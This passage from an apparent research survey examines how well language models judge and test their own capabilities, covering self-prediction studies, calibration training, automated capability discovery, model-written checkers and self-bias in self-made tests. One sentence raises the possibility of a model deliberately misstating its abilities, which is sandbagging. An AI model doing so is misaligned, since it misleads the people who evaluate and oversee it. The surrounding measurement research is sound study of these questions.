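To look for such a signal, Ashuach and colleagues recorded the models' *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether the subject would answer correctly. One probe used the subject's hidden states, and the others used those of outside models. The researchers trained every probe on all kinds of questions, then scored it separately on those where the subject and the outside model had opposite results.

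Across all questions, the subject's hidden states gave no consistent advantage over outsiders' hidden states, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues. On the factual questions where the models disagreed, the subject's hidden states did better in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as both a subject and an outsider, the advantage ranged from zero to 0.034 AUROC and was statistically significant in nine of 12 cases. In mathematics, outsiders' hidden states generally did at least as well as the subject's own, even where the models disagreed.

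One explanation is that the difficulty of a factual question depends on what each model happened to memorise, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the models' early layers and grew in later ones, which fits retrieval from memory. Ashuach and colleagues have not tested this explanation by altering the hidden states to see whether the answers change.

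Choosing only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Any sign in its hidden states that it will succeed is now misleading about the subject, which always has the opposite result. The same selection gave the subject no advantage in mathematics, so it probably doesn't explain all of the subject's advantage on factual questions, but it may exaggerate that advantage.

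These findings conflict with the broad claim that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness, but not with the measurements behind it, which cover agreements and disagreements together. The findings also concern signals that researchers can read from a model's internals, which don't necessarily affect the percentage the model writes when asked for one.

### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

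A model that misjudges its abilities might still accurately predict how it will behave. For example, it could correctly explain that it bases its heart disease diagnoses mainly on age. That explanation would help a reader predict its diagnoses, even if they were all wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations in this way. They gave 18 models short descriptions, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a two-way judgement with an explanation. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case that differed in at most two details. The researchers scored an explanation by

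(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it),

which is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removed. For the 18 models, that share ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed a larger share of errors in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, they removed 35.9% of errors, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some of the advantage may come from the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, also had a small advantage.

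About 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five models used as predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a much more negative conclusion about how well models predict their own behaviour. They asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, then compared the predictions with measured rates. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.24. It was 0.28 when the same models answered for "capable AI agents in general", a difference that could be due to chance. The average of other models'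 predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's actual rates, at 0.35.

One of the nine tests measured which subjects a model does well in, which is close to what a capability self-map records. Models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.43 with their actual scores, and their predictions about AI agents in general correlated at 0.40. The average of other models' actual scores correlated at 0.83, because models largely find the same subjects hard. The researchers estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in this test was specific to one model, so even perfect self-knowledge could have added little.

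Models predicted higher capability scores and less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. This suggests that some overconfidence comes from asking models about themselves, but Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated.

A model can misjudge itself by predicting its own behavior from what it knows about people. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to call any of several common built-in functions in its code for a problem about nested brackets. Claude answered 92%, reasoning that programmers usually solve such problems with the function `max`. That was a reasonable guess about programmers, but only one of Claude's five attempts used any of the functions.

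Mayne and colleagues and Blandfort and Pawar report conflicting results on whether models have special insight into their own behaviour, although their tasks differ. Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanation of one decision helps to predict a very similar one, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation behind a single response may contain information about that response, but that no single computation contains a rate across situations. If this conjecture is right, it is a serious problem for self-reports in a capability self-map, because the entries are rates.

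Training can improve a model's predictions about its own individual responses, but this does not by itself show that the model has privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved even on prompts from sources not used in training, but the researchers do not claim that the models used introspection. Zeng and colleagues also improved such predictions through training, and when they compared models, they found no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access.

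A model's similarity to itself might explain the positive results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier dispute in which Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. A later paper replied that models are better at predicting similar models, and that each model is most similar to itself. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found could arise in the same way, if a model's explanation reflects assumptions it will apply again in the next case. Such explanations would still be useful to a reader, but they wouldn't show that the model has access to its own workings.

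### No record of past results

Human forecasters improve by writing down their predictions and checking them later, but a language model normally begins a task without a record of which similar tasks it has passed and failed. Xiao and colleagues consider this missing history a key reason for poor confidence estimates. They point out that the memory features in products such as ChatGPT don't provide this history, because they store scattered details from conversations rather than a systematic record of which answers were right. The missing history may also explain why models keep making the same errors, which a lack of privileged self-knowledge does not.

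The improvement from training on graded records supports this view. Records can also help without training. When Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B five similar past questions with their results, its accuracy at predicting Gemma3-27B's success rose from 80.7% to 83.3%, and its average calibration error fell from 16.6 to 11.9 points. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit.

Models don't seem to make especially good use of their own records. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their measured rates in some situations and asked them to predict the rest. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, no model's average prediction fell to the true 50%, even though every model could see its past failures.

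Missing feedback also can't explain why models overestimate their abilities more often than they underestimate them. A forecaster who never learns the results could just as easily guess too low. Missing feedback probably lets overconfidence persist, while something else causes it.

### Descriptions of older systems

Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed, so much of its information about language models concerns earlier ones. The model may therefore have learned to describe outdated abilities and limits as its own. This is conjecture, and none of the experiments described here tests it directly. Because new models are usually stronger than old ones, outdated descriptions should make a model underrate itself. They might explain why a model denies being able to do something it can do, but they are a poor explanation of overconfidence.

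Blandfort and Pawar make the related suggestion that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. This would explain why different models give such similar answers about themselves, but the researchers did not trace those answers to any training text.

The nearest evidence comes from studies that trained models further. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched the models as they were before this training. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem, because they usually took the correct training answers from the original model. They judged this acceptable because the training made only small changes. A self-description can therefore be out of date as soon as training ends,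 whatever the original training text contained.

### Training that rewards answers

The best-supported of these causes is how developers train models to reason. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, and training makes rewarded kinds of response more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance gets 0, so guessing has the higher average reward whenever it has any chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that this reward scheme often makes calibration worse.

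*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B. The model's average confidence increased as it trained on mathematics with this kind of reward. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This increase supports the explanation, but most of the overconfidence predated this training. The result also comes from only one small model and one competition.

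A reward for correct answers alone puts no direct pressure on the percentage a model states, because the model earns the same whether it claims 50% or 90%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* changes this by subtracting a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated probability, the reward is

y − (c − y)².

A model that states confidence c and has a true chance of success p earns an average reward of p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². This reaches its maximum, p², when c = p. A model with a 50% chance earns 0.25 on average if it states 50% and only 0.09 if it states 90%. It can also earn more by becoming more accurate, since p² rises with p. Training with this reward substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions the training had not covered.

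That method scores confidence alongside the answer. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) comes closer to addressing confidence before an attempt, because it trains a model on the gap between its belief beforehand and the actual outcome. It reports better calibration and performance, both on short tasks with checkable answers and on longer tasks where the model acts as a personal assistant.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models also use only a handful of values when they write percentages as text, so many tasks get the same number and the forecasts can't rank them. It argues that rewarding correct answers doesn't produce good calibration, which needs its own training. The success of that training shows that incentives can reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't prove that a lack of incentives caused all of it.

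### Tools and settings the model cannot see

A model's success also depends on its setup. Claude Opus 4.6's scores on spreadsheet requests, for example, varied widely with the interface it worked through. Unless the request includes such details, a model can't know which tools it will have, how many steps it may take or how long it may reason, and a question about its success at "spreadsheet tasks" has no single right answer.

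Settings affect a model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question with reasoning switched on but refused it with reasoning switched off. The idea that models misjudge their abilities because they can't see their settings is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by asking models to forecast their own performance with and without a full list of their tools and limits, then checking which forecasts are closer to the results.

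Hidden tools can't be the main cause of overconfidence, because every model Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident on short Python tasks that required no tools.

A model could also misstate its abilities on purpose, and experiments like these cannot always distinguish that from ignorance.

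## How a model writes and runs tests of itself

A test can show what a model can do even if the model predicts its own results poorly. The model can also do most of the testing itself. In February 2025, Lu and colleagues published Automated Capability Discovery, a system for such testing. They ran it first with GPT-4o as test writer, subject and grader, then with other pairs of test writer and subject.

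### From a proposal to a tested task

In each round, the test writer proposes a *task family*, a small group of tasks that probe the same skill. The researchers started an archive of accepted families with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. The test writer receives the code of one earlier family that the subject passed, along with summaries of several others, and has to propose something different.

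The test writer produces each task family as a short Python program with three parts. One part holds the data for two tasks, another produces the instructions for the subject, and the third scores an answer as 1 or 0. For a "Hello, world!" task, the scoring part checks that the answer matches the greeting. For a short story task, it sends the answer to a GPT-4o judge with a list of criteria, such as a length of at least 200 words, and the judge replies yes or no. The test writer's instructions are to use the judge unless code would work better.

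The subject then tries the tasks, and the test writer can revise the family up to five times after seeing the results. The test writer checks for programming errors, unclear wording, instructions that give away the answer, and ways to pass without doing the task. It can also make the tasks harder or easier, so the pass rate over the whole archive depends partly on how hard the test writer made them.

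The system then applies a *novelty filter*. A separate OpenAI model turns the family's name, description and other details into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system finds the five families in the archive with the closest embeddings and prompts GPT-4o to judge whether the new family is "interestingly new" compared with them. If the answer is no, the system discards the new family.

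The subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step each time, and only its final answer goes to the grader. It passes if at least 60% of the attempts, or three of the five, succeed. The archive lists consistent successes as "discovered capabilities" and consistent failures as "failure modes". With only five attempts, a model that succeeds 40% of the time would still pass about 32% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

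After the last round, a program reduces the embeddings to a two-dimensional map and groups neighbouring families into clusters of at least 16. GPT-4o names each cluster. The test writer then chooses up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures from each cluster, comments on them, and combines its comments into a capability report.

### An origami task and its entry in the report

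One family in GPT-4o's archive, `origami_instructions`, is about interpreting origami instructions and writing new ones. GPT-4o rated how difficult the family would be for people at 4 out of 5. In one task, GPT-4o had to describe the result of folding a square of paper in half along both diagonals and both middle lines, unfolding it after each fold. It correctly answered that the creases form an asterisk and divide the square into eight triangles. The grader passed the answer, and the family's success rate was 100%.

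The clustering program put this family in a group of 34 families about step-by-step instructions. The group's success rate is 92.9% in the capability report but 97.1% in Lu and colleagues' own list of clusters. The first figure is probably the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second the share of families that passed. With five attempts for each family, 158 successes in 170 attempts would give 92.9%, and 33 passes among the 34 families would give 97.1%.

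GPT-4o chose the origami answer as one of the group's surprising successes. It wrote that the answer indicated "a robust capacity for understanding and visualizing procedural instructions", and the report's overview cites origami as a sign of strong spatial reasoning. But GPT-4o passed 74.5% of the archive's cluster of 51 families about moving, navigating and transforming things in space, its third-lowest rate in 25 clusters. The overview also cites chess and pathfinding tasks as evidence of weak spatial reasoning, and doesn't reconcile the two claims. The cluster rates are a better guide than the prose. Lu and colleagues recommend using the system alongside existing tests, with people reviewing which examples are worth reporting.

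### Three runs of 5,000 rounds

Lu and colleagues ran the full system with three combinations of models.

| Test writer | Subject | New families | Share of rounds | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 28% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% | 46 |

The first run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task family that passed the novelty filter. This is still far less than it would cost to pay a person to write and test one. Lu and colleagues give a figure of about ten cents a task, but that is the cost of each round.

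GPT-4o passed every family in four of its 25 clusters: legal texts, dialogue, metaphors and recipes. It did worst on advanced mathematics (54.8%) and puzzles (70.2%). Some of this difference is surely real, but grading may exaggerate it. A program can check the answer to a sum, but the GPT-4o judge usually grades recipes and invented dialogues, and it has few definite grounds for failing them.

The results for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, show that a test writer can find failures it could not have known about beforehand. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before this version of Llama came out in July 2024. In GPT-4o's tests, Llama failed to rotate a three-by-three grid of numbers, and on a logic puzzle it repeated itself until it ran out of space. It passed only 28% of the puzzle families that GPT-4o wrote for it.

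### What survey participants could judge

Lu and colleagues checked the run in which GPT-4o tested itself by surveying people with experience of language models. Participants read a task family's description and instructions, said whether the task made sense, and rated its difficulty. They then read GPT-4o's answer and said whether it was correct. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid.

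The system's grades agreed with the participants' grades with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of *precision* (P), the share of the system's passes that participants also passed, and *recall* (R), the share of participants' passes that the system also passed. It is low if either one is low.

A system with an F1 of 0.86 can still disagree with people on many answers. Suppose people pass 70 of 100 answers, the system passes 75, and 62 answers pass with both. Precision is 62/75, recall is 62/70 and F1 is about 0.86, but the system and people disagree on 21 answers. A grader that passed everything would score 0.82 on the same answers, because F1 doesn't count correctly failed answers. Averaging the F1 for passes with the F1 for failures avoids this problem, and Lu and colleagues describe the scores they plot by difficulty as class-balanced.

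The system tended to grade leniently. Its grades matched participants' grades well on easier tasks but less well on those participants rated "very difficult". It gave passing grades on hard tasks about as often as on easy ones, while the participants' pass rate dropped steeply with difficulty. A capability self-map built from the system's grades is therefore least reliable for the hardest tasks, where people most need to know a model's limits.

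The participants' grades aren't a fully reliable standard either. Participants earned $0.25 per task and an average of $15.79 per hour, which implies they spent just under a minute on each task. That is enough time to tell whether instructions are clear or whether a story has a beginning, middle and end, but subtle faults are much easier to miss. Lu and colleagues seem to have missed some themselves in the examples they highlight.

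In one example, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer began with "Dog". A program that followed the steps literally would give the same answer, because the second step leaves no lowercase "dog" to replace. Lu and colleagues, however, present the answer as a failure to follow simple instructions.

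In another example, which they present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, GPT-4o has to find a solid object that matches three views. The front view is a square four units high with a triangle three units high on top, for a total height of seven units. The side view is five units high, including the triangle. No object fits both views, at least on the plain reading of the instructions, so the task has no correct answer.

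Some answers are hard to judge without specialist knowledge. The survey did not cover the run in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tests. In that run, GPT-4o had to write equations for an imaginary cave ecosystem that lives on light from glowing crystals. In its equations, the crystals both grow and decay in proportion to their number, so they multiply or dwindle forever unless the two rates are exactly equal. GPT-4o described an equilibrium with crystals, algae, fish and predators without noting this condition, and Lu and colleagues list the answer as a success. Someone without a background in differential equations would be unlikely to notice the problem.

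The judge also marked some correct answers wrong. For example, it failed GPT-4o's solution of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, although the model had correctly given 1 and −2.5. Lu and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the way the software extracts answers.

The researchers also wanted to know which results were surprising. Participants called about 37% of results surprising, too many to be a useful filter, and GPT-4o was poor at predicting what people would find surprising, so they chose the paper's examples by hand.

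### How much of a model's ability the tests reach

*Coverage* is the share of a model's abilities and failures that its tests reach. Nobody can calculate it directly, because nobody has a complete list of those abilities and failures. Researchers have to look for indirect signs, such as whether new tests mostly repeat earlier ones.

In GPT-4o's run, about 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty filter after 5,000 rounds. Lu and colleagues conclude that the search hadn't yet uncovered everything GPT-4o can do. That is very likely true, but the 20% depends on how strict the filter is, and a lenient filter could keep accepting similar tasks as new indefinitely. This filter compares each proposal with only five neighbours, and GPT-4o decides whether the proposal is new. It accepted a second origami family, about writing folding instructions for figures such as a crane, although the first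 family's description already included writing instructions.

The same caution applies to the 2,873 families from Claude Sonnet 3.5. Nine of the 46 clusters these families form have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music, quantum-inspired storytelling and quantum biology. Those nine contain 633 families, or 22% of them. Tasks that combine one fashionable idea with many subjects differ from their neighbours but may not test different abilities.

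A more basic objection is that a test writer can't test a skill it never thinks of. The Llama results partly answer this, since GPT-4o only had to think of a kind of task to find failures it didn't expect. But if it never proposes a kind of task, the related abilities and failures stay hidden, however many rounds it runs. Repeating the search with the same model doesn't seem to help much. Lu and colleagues ran three shorter searches of 500 rounds from different random starting points, and the tasks fell into roughly the same areas each time. They see this as evidence that the method gives a stable "signature" of a model's capabilities, but one would equally expect this result if GPT-4o had the same blind spots on every run.

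Changing the test writer helps find new tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 covered many of the same topics as GPT-4o and added tasks that GPT-4o had not written, such as designing languages for alien species. GPT-4o's list has clusters on recipes, contracts and debugging, which don't appear in the names of Claude's clusters. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several test writers.

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) turns that idea into a game. Over 50 rounds, each model writes questions for all the others and must also try to answer its own. A question counts only if it has a single checkable answer and enough plausible wrong ones. The models can see how others did on earlier questions, so they can search for each other's weaknesses.

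Using several models to write tests widens the search, but it doesn't show how much the search still misses. Models trained on similar text may overlook the same things, and they all work within the limits of the system. Lu and colleagues' system handles only single written exchanges, with responses of up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 750 words. It therefore can't measure how well a model repairs a large program or uses a website, whichever model writes the tests.

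### Choosing the most informative next test

Testing even a modest list of skills thoroughly can take a lot of effort. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) try to reduce that effort with a method called Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), which predicts results on untested skills.

A test writer first divides a field into areas and skills. For mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed 78 skills in 10 areas and wrote 8,529 problems with solutions, about 109 per skill. An embedding model then placed the skills on a map based on their descriptions, so "linear equations" should be nearer to "factoring expressions" than to a geometry skill. ACE treats the subject's score as a smooth function over this map, so it predicts similar scores on neighbouring skills.

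To estimate the function, Afkanpour and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives each untested skill a predicted score and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the variance is σ² everywhere before testing. With a common formula for similarity, one exact result reduces the variance of a skill at distance d to

σ²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)),

where ℓ sets how far the influence of a result extends. For a skill at a distance of half ℓ, the result removes 78% of the variance. At twice ℓ, it removes only 2%. Testing a second skill right beside the first is therefore mostly a waste.

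The researchers compared two rules for picking the next skill to test. The first picks the skill with the highest variance, which may be isolated and reveal little about the rest. The second picks the skill whose result should most reduce the average variance of the untested skills. They tried both rules on the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, choosing from half of the 78 skills and predicting scores on the other half. Prediction errors fell at a similar pace under both rules, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. This comparison doesn't show how many tests either rule saves over picking skills at random.

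Assuming smoothness is also risky. In the spreadsheet study by Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, models did well on formulas and almost always failed on pivot tables, although descriptions of the two skills would probably be close together on such a map. A success on formulas would then raise the predicted score for pivot tables and make testing them seem less urgent.

The problems were good, at least in mathematics. The same o4-mini model that wrote the solutions also checked them, and the researchers reviewed 180 problems by hand. The automatic check had rejected seven of the eight solutions they found to be wrong, but also 14 (8%) of the 172 they found to be correct. The researchers also found that many problems for the same skill were too alike, so 109 problems may provide less information than 109 more varied ones would.

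*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Google DeepMind, bases its predictions on other models' past results. It identifies which questions earlier models tended to pass or fail together, then uses these patterns to choose questions for a new model. It estimated a model's average score to within one percentage point with 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods, and often needed no more than 27.

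ProEval can also write new tests to look for failures. Huang and colleagues have the system choose a topic first and then write a test on it, because a generator that starts from known failures can easily keep producing variations on one of them. This approach found more varied failures than other methods that use language models to write tests, and found them at about two to five times the rate.

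These savings depend on the new model resembling earlier ones. When fewer than three of the earlier models are similar enough, ProEval gives no estimate. It is therefore a good way to update a map for a new version of a familiar model. Past results are much less useful for finding an ability that no earlier model had.

### Tasks and models that evolve together

Automated Capability Discovery varies the tasks but tests the same model throughout. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a system that varies both the tasks and the models. It starts with a few small models trained from the same base model, creates new ones by mixing the weights of existing models and adding random variation, and keeps those that solve tasks the better-scoring models don't.

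A larger model writes the tasks, using a method adapted from Lu and colleagues. The larger model takes an existing task and makes it harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the current models passed it. It must then attempt the new task, which exposes errors in the scoring code. The tasks become more demanding as the models improve. Three experts reviewed 47 of these tasks and judged 97.8% correct and 68.9% unlike standard benchmarks. They judged only 10.2% of 49 tasks taken from actual benchmarks to be unlike standard benchmarks.

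Dai and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight evolved models scored 10.2 points higher on average than a single, much larger model, but the groups had eight attempts at each question and the larger model had one. The groups' lead over eight attempts by one ordinary small model was only 2.0 points, so about eight of the ten points come from the extra attempts.

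AC/DC is less suitable for mapping limits because it removes any new task that no model could solve and puts the parent task back. This gets rid of broken tasks, and models can't learn much from impossible ones. But it also removes sound tasks that are beyond all the current models, which a record of weaknesses should include. Lu and colleagues keep failed tasks, so their archive can record such limits, though some of its failures will be due to faulty tasks.

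Dai and colleagues acknowledge that using one fixed test writer restricts the search, and that language models' limited creativity remains a bottleneck. They suggest letting the evolved models write tasks too.

### Tests for agents and long tasks

Agents are harder to test because they change things, such as files, bookings or bank records. A test needs a working environment for the agent to act in and a program that inspects the result. In several recent systems, models write these tests, mostly to produce training material, but the same tests could be used in a capability self-map.

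All of these systems have to make sure that a task is possible and that its checker works. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), an agent first explores its tools, then writes a task together with a checking program, a solution and some examples of failure. The system tests the checking program against the solution and the failures to filter out poor tasks. Training on the remaining tasks more than doubled the performance of Llama 3.1 8B on two existing tests of tool use, which is good evidence that the tasks were meaningful.

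*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) does something similar with artificial copies of websites. A program goes through each task to confirm that it works and records what a correct answer must include, such as the name of an apartment building. *AutoGym* (2026) specifies the solution before the task, so nobody has to work out the right outcome afterwards.

*ZeroSumEval* (2025) gives a simple example of writing a question from its answer. The software picked 439 at random and prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a question with that answer. Claude asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7. Claude then had to solve the question without being shown the answer. This procedure screens out many broken questions, but it also rejects sound ones that the model can write but not solve.

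Even the newest models often write checkers that reject valid solutions to agent tasks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks and tested the programs on 4,993 valid and invalid solutions. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones.

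The GPT-4o judge was too generous, but these programs are too strict. If an agent succeeded 80% of the time and a checker had GPT-6 Astra's average error rates, the map would show a success rate of about 55%. The error would also be uneven across tasks. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution they checked. A self-map built with such checkers would show a success rate of zero on some tasks that the agent can do.

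In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. All nine valid test solutions used that lookup, so the checker rejected them. The model had tested its checker, but its own trial solution left out the lookup too. Even that solution failed, because the model had used up its allowance of test runs, and it submitted the checker anyway. Yin and colleagues recommend first confirming that a checker accepts at least one correct solution, which would expose a checker that rejects everything, and then trying other solutions that the task permits.

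Checkers written by people can be faulty too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from seven published benchmarks and dropped 45 because of defects in the original tests. Most of these came from a benchmark whose software counted skipped tests as passes.

In long tasks, it is also hard to find where an attempt went wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude agents in four fields and used a model to identify the cause of each failure. The model's agreement with people was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people's agreement with each other was 0.61. A model can therefore probably help explain why long tasks failed, although the disagreement among people shows that the causes aren't always clear.

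Running time is another obstacle. At five attempts each, the 1,330 families that GPT-4o wrote needed at least 6,650 attempts, which is manageable for short written answers. If each attempt took an agent an hour, they would take more than nine months of continuous running. A self-map of long tasks will have to rest on far fewer tests, so the system's choice of tests matters much more.

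## Why models score too well on tests they wrote

Faulty tests can raise or lower any model's score. A model also has an advantage, called *self-bias*, on a test it wrote, because its own questions, answer keys and grading tend to suit it better than they suit other models.

Suppose a model writes a spreadsheet test for itself. It may choose topics it is good at, such as formulas, and leave out pivot tables. It may word the requests in ways it finds easy to follow. As in the earlier standard-deviation example, it may repeat a mistake from its answer key when it takes the test. If it also grades answers that can't have a key, such as a comment on a sales forecast, it may pass its own weak ones. Each problem needs its own remedy, since covering more topics, for example, won't correct the answer key.

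### Wrong answers that match the key

Suppose a model writes 100 questions and its answer key is right on 80 of them. When it takes the test later, it repeats 95% of its right answers, which is 76, and 75% of its wrong ones, which is 15. It scores 91% by its own key but 76% by a correct key, if every answer it changed is wrong. The 15-point difference comes from mistakes that match mistakes in its key.

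The model changed its answer on five of the questions with a wrong key, and some of those new answers could be right. If all five are, the correct score is 81% and the inflation is 10 points. In general, let e be the share of questions with a wrong key. On those questions, let r be the chance that the model repeats the key's answer and c the chance that it gives the right one. Its score is then too high by

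e × (r − c).

A model that makes different mistakes is penalised under the same key. Suppose a second model gets 72 of the 80 correctly keyed questions right and 12 of the other 20, so its true score is 84%. If it matches three of the wrong entries, it scores 75% against the key. The first model now appears to be 16 points ahead when it is really 8 points behind.

The 75% repeat rate is invented, but models do repeat many of their mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors. If newer models follow this pattern, they will repeat a larger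 share of their remaining mistakes when retested.

An answer key is also hard to clean up by answering each question several times and keeping only the stable answers, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that treats variation between samples as a sign of error. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, it separated errors that varied between samples from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For errors that stayed the same, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

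### Measuring the advantage

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured self-bias in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model wrote multiple-choice tests of mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. Because some tests are harder than others, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test. They did the same with a human-made benchmark for each subject (MATH and MMLU-Pro) and took the difference:

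self-bias = (model's score ÷ reference average) on its own test − (model's score ÷ reference average) on the human-made test.

If the reference models average 60% on both tests, and a model scores 66% on the human-made test and 72% on its own, the ratios of its scores to theirs are 1.1 and 1.2, so its self-bias is 0.1. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With a reference average of 60%, those values would be about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

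Some models did relatively worse on nearly every model-written test than on the human-made one. A statistical check suggested that the human-made questions were in their training data. That would make their self-bias look too small and other models' too large. These distortions should largely cancel out in the averages, because the same seven models also served as references.

To find out where the advantage came from, Yuan and colleagues changed one ingredient of the test at a time.

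| Source of self-bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Human-written questions that the model reworded, with the human key | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable topics | The model's questions, with wording and answers by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answer key | Human-written questions with the model's key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| All together | The model's own test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

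Wrong keys account for 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. But the parts add up to 0.137 and 0.068, more than the total self-bias, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The separate tests may overstate the effect of wrong keys, because a model probably makes more mistakes on somebody else's questions than on questions it chose to write.

In the test for favourable topics, people were meant to reword and answer each model's questions, but that was too much work, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. If o3-mini shares mistakes with a tested model, the test counts those mistakes as strength in the topic. The figures for wrong answer keys don't have this problem, because they compare each model's key with the benchmark's human answers.

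Yuan and colleagues also prove that models score higher on average when each one supplies its own key. Suppose T models answer a question, and model i gives answer y with probability pᵢ(y). If each model draws its key and its test answer separately from these probabilities, the average score with a model's own key exceeds the average over all pairings of key writer and test taker by

(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

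A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer alike. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model chooses the first 90% of the time while another chooses it 30% of the time. They score 82% and 58% on their own keys, an average of 70%. Each scores 34% on the other's key, so the average over all four pairings is 52%. The formula gives the same 18-point difference.

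The proof doesn't depend on which answer is right, because agreement alone produces the effect. It also applies only to the average. For example, a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time matches its own key 52% of the time, but it matches a key that always has the more frequent answer 60% of the time.

### When a model also grades the answers

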